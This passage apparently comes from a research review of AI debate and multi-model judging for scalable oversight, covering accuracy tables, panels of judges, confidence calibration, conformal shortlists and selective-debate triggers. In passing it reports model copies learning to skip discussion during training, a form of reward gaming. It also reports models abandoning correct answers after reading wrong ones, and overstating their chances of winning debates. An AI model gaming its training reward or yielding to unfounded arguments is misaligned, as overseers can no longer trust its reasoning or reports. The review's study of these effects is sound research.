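| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 2.6 | 8.9 |

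Only the improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. With a single adviser, people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. When people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic, they were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question, but this difference could be due to chance.

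Debate affected people and models differently partly because they started with different levels of accuracy. Among people who were right before the debate, 10.5% changed to the wrong answer, the same rate as Claude Sonnet 4. But Sonnet started with twice the share of right answers, so it had more to lose and far fewer mistakes to correct. People also corrected 35% of their mistakes, compared with Sonnet's 18%. If people had started with Sonnet's accuracy and changed their minds at these rates, the debate would have lowered their score by about four points. The real effect could be better than that, because people who know more about a topic might also be harder to mislead. GPT-5.2 started at almost the same level as Sonnet but still gained, because it corrected 43% of its mistakes and changed only about 1% of its right answers.

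Three small open models were less accurate after the debates. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma's drop was statistically significant. The order of the arguments strongly influenced all three models. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the side with the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second.

Because the proprietary models already knew most of the answers, Carro and colleagues also ran versions in which the prompt gave a model either a true or a false belief about the general topic. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told the models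 to answer from the assigned perspective but to abandon it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Some of the differences between the models may therefore come from how each one handled these conflicting instructions.

### Judges who confer

Some of the people discussed the debate in groups of two to four before giving a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate. After the discussion it was 62.2%, though they were more confident. The researchers also grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when confident voters were given more weight.

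The researchers built panels that mixed judges assigned true beliefs with judges assigned false ones, so most panels started near 50% accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after they conferred. In these panels, copies in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for copies in the majority. A vote among three copies that didn't confer was right 53.8% of the time.

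Correct minorities held out more often in panels of different models than in panels of copies. In panels of seven Sonnet copies, judges with a true belief who were in the minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with a false belief moved to it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of five different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. After conferring, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in the mixed panels and fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in the panels of copies. The mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models or the personas made the difference. The jar-estimation study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had a similar result without personas, which suggests that the models did.

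Debate also lowered the confidence of the judges on these panels, by 3.3 to 4.7 points out of 100 on average, and conferring restored only part of this. The fall occurred in judges with true and false beliefs alike, whereas a useful fall would come mainly from judges who were wrong. The confidence of the single proprietary judges with no assigned belief hardly changed, apart from a 1.4-point fall for Claude Sonnet 4, while that of people judging alone rose from 58 to 68.

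*SLMJury* (2026) likewise found little benefit from having small models judge together. The best three-model vote was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55%, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. Every debate among the judges scored lower than its strongest member alone. Model judges may also disagree about who won an argument. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a study mainly of debaters' overconfidence, an AI jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions.

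### When the judge is the same model

When one model supplies both debaters and the judge, and all three read the same question, the debaters have no story that is hidden from the judge. The debate can therefore help only if an argument exposes a mistake that the model can recognise but did not notice.

A model asked whether 2100 will be a leap year might say yes because 2100 is divisible by 4. An opponent can object that a year ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400, which 2100 isn't. A judge with the same weights probably knows this rule, and checking an objection is often easier than thinking of it. But debate can't supply a fact that the model never learned, such as a stranger's birthday.

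Debate helps much less when the judge can see everything the debaters see, even if the debaters are more capable than the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks, including maths, logic and questions about images. On the tasks without hidden information, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering the question directly. They also note that Khan and colleagues had tried a few such tasks with the same model as debater and judge, and found debate no better than a direct answer.

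Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge that can see everything. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. A second copy of the stronger model, the critic, decided whether to agree and gave its reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a version that had no critic, and scored the judges on a measure (macro-F1) that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight:

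| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Change from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

(A simpler prompt reduced the third gain to 7.3 points. The last two changes could be due to chance.)

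In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. It solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone but judged 76% to 91% of the solutions correctly. Debate helped only three of the pairs, so an advantage in checking is not enough. Those were the pairs in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objection for itself. The gpt-oss judge mostly summarised what the critic had written. Among its correct verdicts, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

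If the critic and the judge are the same model, with the same information and the same amount of reasoning, they should be equally good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. By this test, a model judging its own debate should gain nothing, like the two pairs that showed no gain. A second opinion of equal quality might still help a little, but so would asking the judge several times and taking a vote. The pattern is based on only five pairs, none of which used one model in every role.

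Few experiments have put a single model in every role and compared the verdict with a vote, and their results are mixed. Liang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play both sides and the judge, and these debates beat a vote on trick questions. Those questions resemble the leap-year case, since the objection is easy to follow once someone raises it. Abbasloo and Cheng found that untrained Qwen3-8B became less accurate when it ruled on an objection to its own answer, and that even after training, doing so helped very little. This is a harder test of judgement than a debate before a fresh copy, because the model was judging an answer it had already given.

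Elasky and colleagues also found that the whole benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of rebuttal did not change the judges' scores, so one answer, one critique and one verdict would have worked as well as the full debate. A model acting as its own critic could gain an advantage by reasoning longer about the objection than about the verdict, but any improvement might then come from the extra reasoning.

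## What arguing does to a model's confidence, and when to argue at all

When copies of a model vote on an answer, a narrow majority suggests the answer may be wrong. Debate tends to remove this warning, because copies that start out divided usually end up unanimous. Models can also state their confidence directly, but those statements are useful only if they still track accuracy after an argument.

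### Bets on winning a debate

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* describes an experiment in which ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, argued over six policy motions. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model bet between 0 and 100 on its own chance of winning and explained its bet privately. The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four conditions, with these average bets:

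| Opponent | After opening (%) | After rebuttal (%) | After final speech (%) | Debates that ended with both sides above 75% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7 |
| A copy | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0 |
| A copy, with both sides' bets visible | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3 |
| A copy, with the odds stated as 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0.0 |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so well-calibrated bets must average 50% across the two sides. This holds even if one side of a motion is easier to argue, because the other side should then bet less by the same amount. Models that debated a copy of themselves were therefore overconfident by 14 points after the opening and by 25 points at the end.

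Each model placed its bet just after writing a speech that its opponent had not yet answered, and before reading the opponent's latest speech. The two sides had therefore read different things, and both could have had some reason to feel ahead. The researchers' claim that it is logically impossible for both sides to be confident of winning is thus too strong for any single debate, but a well-calibrated model would allow for its opponent being in the same position.

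Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% brought the average opening bet to 50.0%, but partly because low and high bets happened to cancel out. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36% and GPT-4o mini 57%. The average bet still rose by seven points during the debate. In a separate test that prompted each model to consider why its opponent might win, the average bet rose by only three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

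These bets are about winning an argument, and a policy motion has no factual answer to check. The researchers could not establish who had won, because AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts. US college debaters in an older study also put their chances of winning at about 65% on average, so some overconfidence may be normal for anyone who has to argue an assigned side. Reading an opponent's case did not make the models less sure of winning, but that does not show that debate makes them surer of false facts.

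### Confidence in right and wrong discussions

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks with known answers in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, mostly with teams of three, five or seven open models. Some teams were copies of one model, but many combined different models. In most tasks, each member gave an answer and a confidence score, then read the others' answers, scores and explanations, for up to five rounds.

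Between the first and last rounds, average confidence rose by 5.54 points to 93.1 in discussions that ended with the right answer, and by 10.49 points to 89.3 in those that ended with a wrong one. The averages therefore started at about 88 and 79, and the gap between right and wrong discussions shrank from nearly nine points to less than four. Some of this narrowing was unavoidable because higher scores have less room to rise. But the final scores are still a weaker guide to whether an answer is right than the first ones were.

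How quickly a team agreed was more informative. Teams that agreed in the first round, before reading one another's answers, were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for teams that needed more rounds. Teams also take longer to agree on hard questions, so the extra rounds may not have caused the mistakes.

Larger teams were worse at recognising when a minority was right. In teams of three, a minority that started with the right answer won over the majority in 7.9% of discussions and was overruled in 11.4%. In teams of seven, it won in 2.5% and was overruled in 17.7%. Teams of seven therefore more often agreed on an answer after rejecting a correct one, even though agreement among seven models looks more convincing than agreement among three.

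### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Suppose several copies of a model answer 100 questions, each with two options. The model has learned the correct answers to 40 of them, so every copy gets those right. On 20 others it has learned a misconception, so every copy makes the same mistake. Each copy guesses on the remaining 40, so it gets about 60 of the 100 right.

Suppose five copies answer separately and all agree. If their mistakes were independent, the odds that they are right would be 0.6⁵ to 0.4⁵, or a probability of 88%. But these copies always agree on the 40 questions they know and the 20 they have wrong, and they agree by luck on two or three of the questions they guess. They are right on about 41 of these 62 or 63 unanimous answers, or 66%. With ten copies, assuming independence gives 98%, but the true figure is only 67%.

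Suppose the five copies then debate until they agree, and settle half of the guessed questions correctly. They are now unanimous on all 100 questions and right on 60. Known answers, misconceptions and guesses look the same, and someone who counts the five final answers as independent evidence would still report 88% confidence.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in debates between three different models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 4,158 exam questions with ten options each. About 5% of debates ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer when the models agreed from the start, compared with 23.9% when they started out divided. By the end they were unanimous on 97% of the questions, and about 15% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Copies of a single model would probably share even more mistakes than these three did.

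### Training copies to state honest confidence

One remedy is to make stated confidence more accurate and let it determine how much each answer counts. Zhu and colleagues had copies report a confidence from 0 to 10 with every answer, and trained them with a reward based on

z × log(w) + (1 − z) × log(1 − w)

where w is the stated confidence as a fraction, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best strategy under this reward is honesty. If a model is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 earns an average of −0.61, while stating 0.9 earns −0.76 and stating 0.5 earns −0.69. A further stage of training had the model read other copies' answers and confidence scores before revising, and also rewarded it for a correct final answer.

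The counting model of debate can be modified so that each answer a copy reads adds its confidence to the count instead of adding one. If five copies each have a belief of (3, 2), and right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.4, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to about 0.65 after one round. With equal weights, it would not change. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer drifts upwards in this way if more confident answers are more often right. This condition has to hold in every round, but the findings of Pitre and colleagues suggest that the link between confidence and accuracy weakens as the discussion goes on, at least in untrained models.

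Zhu and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after training with the agreement among repeated samples. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and how often a right answer received a higher score than a wrong one:

| Model | Measure of confidence | Calibration error (points) | Right answer scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stated, before training | 21.7 | 57.6 |
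| Qwen2.5-7B | Stated, after training | 15.3 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement among samples | 15.6 | 85.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated, before training | 25.7 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stated, after training | 16.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement among samples | 15.7 | 85.2 |

Training clearly improved stated confidence, but simply counting how many samples agree was about as well calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence is cheaper because it needs only one sample. In a debate this is less of an advantage, since the copies' first answers already provide several samples. (For the trained Qwen model, Zhu and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.046, which is too low to be compatible with the 75.4% in the table, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong.)

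They also tried starting the debate from more varied answers. The program drew ten answers and picked five that included as many different ones as possible. This raised the chance that at least one of Qwen's starting answers was right from 79.2% to 91.0%. These are average accuracies over six benchmarks, with five copies in each debate:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
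| Single answer | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Varied start, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Trained with confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied start, trained with confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

The best debates beat the vote by 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 points for Llama. But the vote used five answers from an untrained model, while in each debate five copies of a trained model gave 25 answers over five turns. A vote among 25 answers from the trained model would be a fairer baseline. Among the debates with a varied start, training with the confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

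During training, the copies learned to skip the discussion and write only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues countered this by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". These phrases are therefore poor evidence that a trained copy has considered what the others wrote.

### Acting on an answer or handing it over

A system can also leave the models' confidence as it is and learn from past questions how far to trust it. Wang, Xie and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a shortlist of answers instead of a single one:

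1. After a round of debate, each model gives a probability for every option, and the program averages them.
2. On a set of questions with known answers, the program records the average probability that the right answer received.
3. It sets a threshold that about 95% of those right answers meet.
4. On a new question, it keeps every option that meets the threshold. If only one remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it hands the question to a person.

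The threshold adapts to the subject. After the last round it was 26% for maths but 0.3% for law, where the models often gave the right answer almost no probability. If the models gave three options 90%, 6% and 4%, the system would act on the leading option in maths, but in law it would keep all three and ask a person to choose.

The method guarantees that the right answer is on the shortlist at least 95% of the time on average, if new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In practice, the figure ranged from 93.0% to 97.6% across subjects and rounds. The guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops debating as soon as one option is left. It also doesn't mean that when only one option remains, that option is right 95% of the time.

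After the last round, the shortlist had more than one option for 81.9% of the 586 unanimous wrong answers, but also for 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous right ones. If a person reviewed every unanimous answer with more than one option on its shortlist, they would review about 39% of the unanimous answers. The rest would be right about 96% of the time, compared with 85% for all unanimous answers.

The results varied widely by subject. In physics, the method flagged 70.7% of unanimous wrong answers and only 8.4% of right ones. In law, it flagged 97.5% of wrong answers and 95.9% of right ones, so it sent almost everything to a person and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In maths, it caught only four of the 35 wrong answers.

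A much simpler rule, acting only when the leading option averaged at least 95%, did about as well. It flagged 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method's advantages are its guarantee and the shortlist it gives the reviewer.

The length of the shortlist also suggests whether debate made the models' probabilities more informative. In physics, the average list shrank from 2.1 options before debate to 1.3 after it, while still including the right answer about as often. It grew from 3.7 to 4.1 in health, and from 2.8 to 3.0 on a separate set of logic questions with four options. The experiment had no control in which models revised their probabilities alone, so the improvement in physics may not have required debate.

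### Debating only when the first answer looks doubtful

A doubtful answer could also trigger a debate instead of a human review. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) found in *iMAD* that debating every question corrected between 4.9% and 19.1% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, depending on the benchmark, but turned another 3.4% to 14.0% from right to wrong. A good trigger would keep most of the corrections and avoid most of the new errors.

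Their system starts with a single response in which the model answers, argues for a plausible alternative, and states its confidence in each. A program extracts 41 features from the text, including hedging words, sentence complexity and the type of question. A small neural network then estimates whether the answer can stand. If its score is below 0.7, three copies with different roles debate the question. Fan and colleagues trained the network on questions about medical research and images that were not in the tests. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets:

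| Benchmark | Single answer | Selective debate | Debate every time | Vote among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 76.6% (653) | 82.0% (1,300) | 81.9% (4,034) | 77.3% (3,482) |
| MMLU | 86.8% (764) | 89.2% (1,010) | 89.5% (3,348) | 88.2% (3,772) |
| GSM8K | 71.3% (618) | 84.8% (1,025) | 76.4% (3,446) | 74.5% (3,622) |
| Average, with three image benchmarks | 81.1% (1,324) | 86.4% (2,053) | 84.7% (5,701) | 82.2% (7,626) |

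Selective debate used 64% fewer tokens than constant debate and was 1.7 points more accurate on average. Most of the accuracy gain came from GSM8K, where the trigger started a debate for about two-thirds of the wrong first answers and only 4% of the right ones. The trigger may have been detecting unfinished solutions rather than faulty reasoning, since responses were limited to 512 tokens and a solution that breaks off early would be easy for the network to identify. Gemini also scored only 71.3% alone, compared with 88.4% in tests by Yoa and colleagues on a variant of the same benchmark.

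The vote used almost six times as many tokens as a single answer and gained only 1.1 points. Its samples may have varied too little to help much if they were drawn at the default temperature of 0.

Yoa and colleagues use a trigger that needs no training. They look at the probabilities of the tokens in the model's final answer and start a discussion if any of those tokens was improbable or had strong competitors. One copy, the leader, then reads an objection from another copy and revises its answer. If it is still unsure, it reads a supporting response and revises again, with the option of calling on an expert role afterwards. Only the leader revises, and the process ends as soon as its answer passes the test. These are the results on three sets of maths problems, again with average tokens in brackets:

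| Model and benchmark | Single answer | Vote among seven | Debate among three | Selective debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardest MATH problems | 55.7% (1,000) | 56.7% (7,400) | 56.0% (20,300) | 57.1% (1,800) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM-Symbolic | 88.4% (400) | 91.2% (2,600) | 88.6% (5,600) | 93.4% (400) |
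| GPT-4.1 mini, MATH-500 | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, hardest MATH problems | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GSM-Symbolic | 94.4% (300) | 94.8% (2,400) | 93.2% (5,900) | 94.8% (500) |

Selective debate's token savings are much clearer than its gains in accuracy. It used between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens that the vote did, with accuracy as good or slightly better. On MATH-500, Gemini solved only four more of the 500 problems with selective debate than with the vote. There may also be a problem with how GPT-4.1 mini was scored, since it did better on the hardest problems than on MATH-500, which includes easier ones.

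Yoa and colleagues also made one comparison using nearly the same number of tokens for each method. They ran selective debate five times on each MATH-500 problem and took a vote among the results. This scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens per problem, while the vote among seven ordinary answers scored 86.4% with 5,200. The difference is eight problems and could be due to chance.

They also give a formula for the least that selective debate should gain:

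gain ≥ (share of questions that trigger it) × (chance that another copy offers a right answer) × (improvement from reading one)

If 20% of questions trigger a discussion, another copy offers the right answer in half of those discussions, and reading it makes the leader 30 percentage points more likely to be right, then accuracy rises by at least three percentage points. This estimate holds only if discussion does no harm on average when no other copy has the right answer, which is doubtful because copies often give up correct answers after reading wrong ones.

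The trigger also misses mistakes the model makes confidently. When every token in the final answer had a probability of at least 99%, the answer was right 85.5% of the time. About one in seven of these answers was wrong, but a trigger that looks for low probabilities would skip most of them.

### Where debate is safe and where it is useful

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* examines how much a cheap trigger can achieve. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B 300 questions that required combining facts from several passages. They compared a vote among three samples with a debate between two copies that ended in a moderator's verdict, and allowed each method up to 960 tokens. They then grouped the questions by how far the three samples agreed:

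| Three samples | Questions | Vote right (%) | Debate right (%) | Wrong votes that debate corrected | Right votes that debate overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52 | 51 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 43 | 40 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 35 | 16 | 2 |

Debate had a clear advantage only on the 74 questions where all three samples differed. The researchers conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe. But debate was safe there largely because the vote had only about 12 of those questions right, which left few correct answers for debate to overturn. Three different answers also have no majority, so the vote had to pick one without any real support for it. A few more samples might have produced a majority, and the vote could have taken them and still used fewer tokens than debate. On these questions, the typical debate used at least 400 tokens, while the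 typical vote used fewer than 120.

Disagreement did not show where debate was useful. Of the 47 questions on which debate corrected the vote, 17 had three matching answers and 14 had two, so a trigger that waits for three different answers would miss about two-thirds of them. (The abstract says that 66% of the useful cases were unanimous, which fits this table only if the two-to-one splits are included.)

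For Llama, debating only when all three samples differed scored 45.0%, compared with 43.7% for debating every question. For Ministral 3 8B, the same rule scored 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for always voting. Neither difference was statistically significant. A perfect choice between debating and voting on each question would have scored 56.0% with Llama and 58.0% with Ministral, so the rule achieved only 11% and 19% of the possible gain.

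However, no trigger could capture all of that gain, because some of it is luck. If two identical methods each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and try once independently, at least one will be right 75% of the time, but there is no reason to prefer either beforehand. The useful comparison would be with the gain from choosing the better of two separate votes once the correct answer is known.

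The researchers also had Llama question its own answer before deciding whether to debate. On the 127 questions where all three samples agreed, they asked it to give a reason the answer might be wrong and then decide whether to change or keep it. Llama chose to change its answer all 127 times, including on the roughly 66 questions it had right. It may have given in to the challenge or taken the wording of the prompt as an instruction to change.
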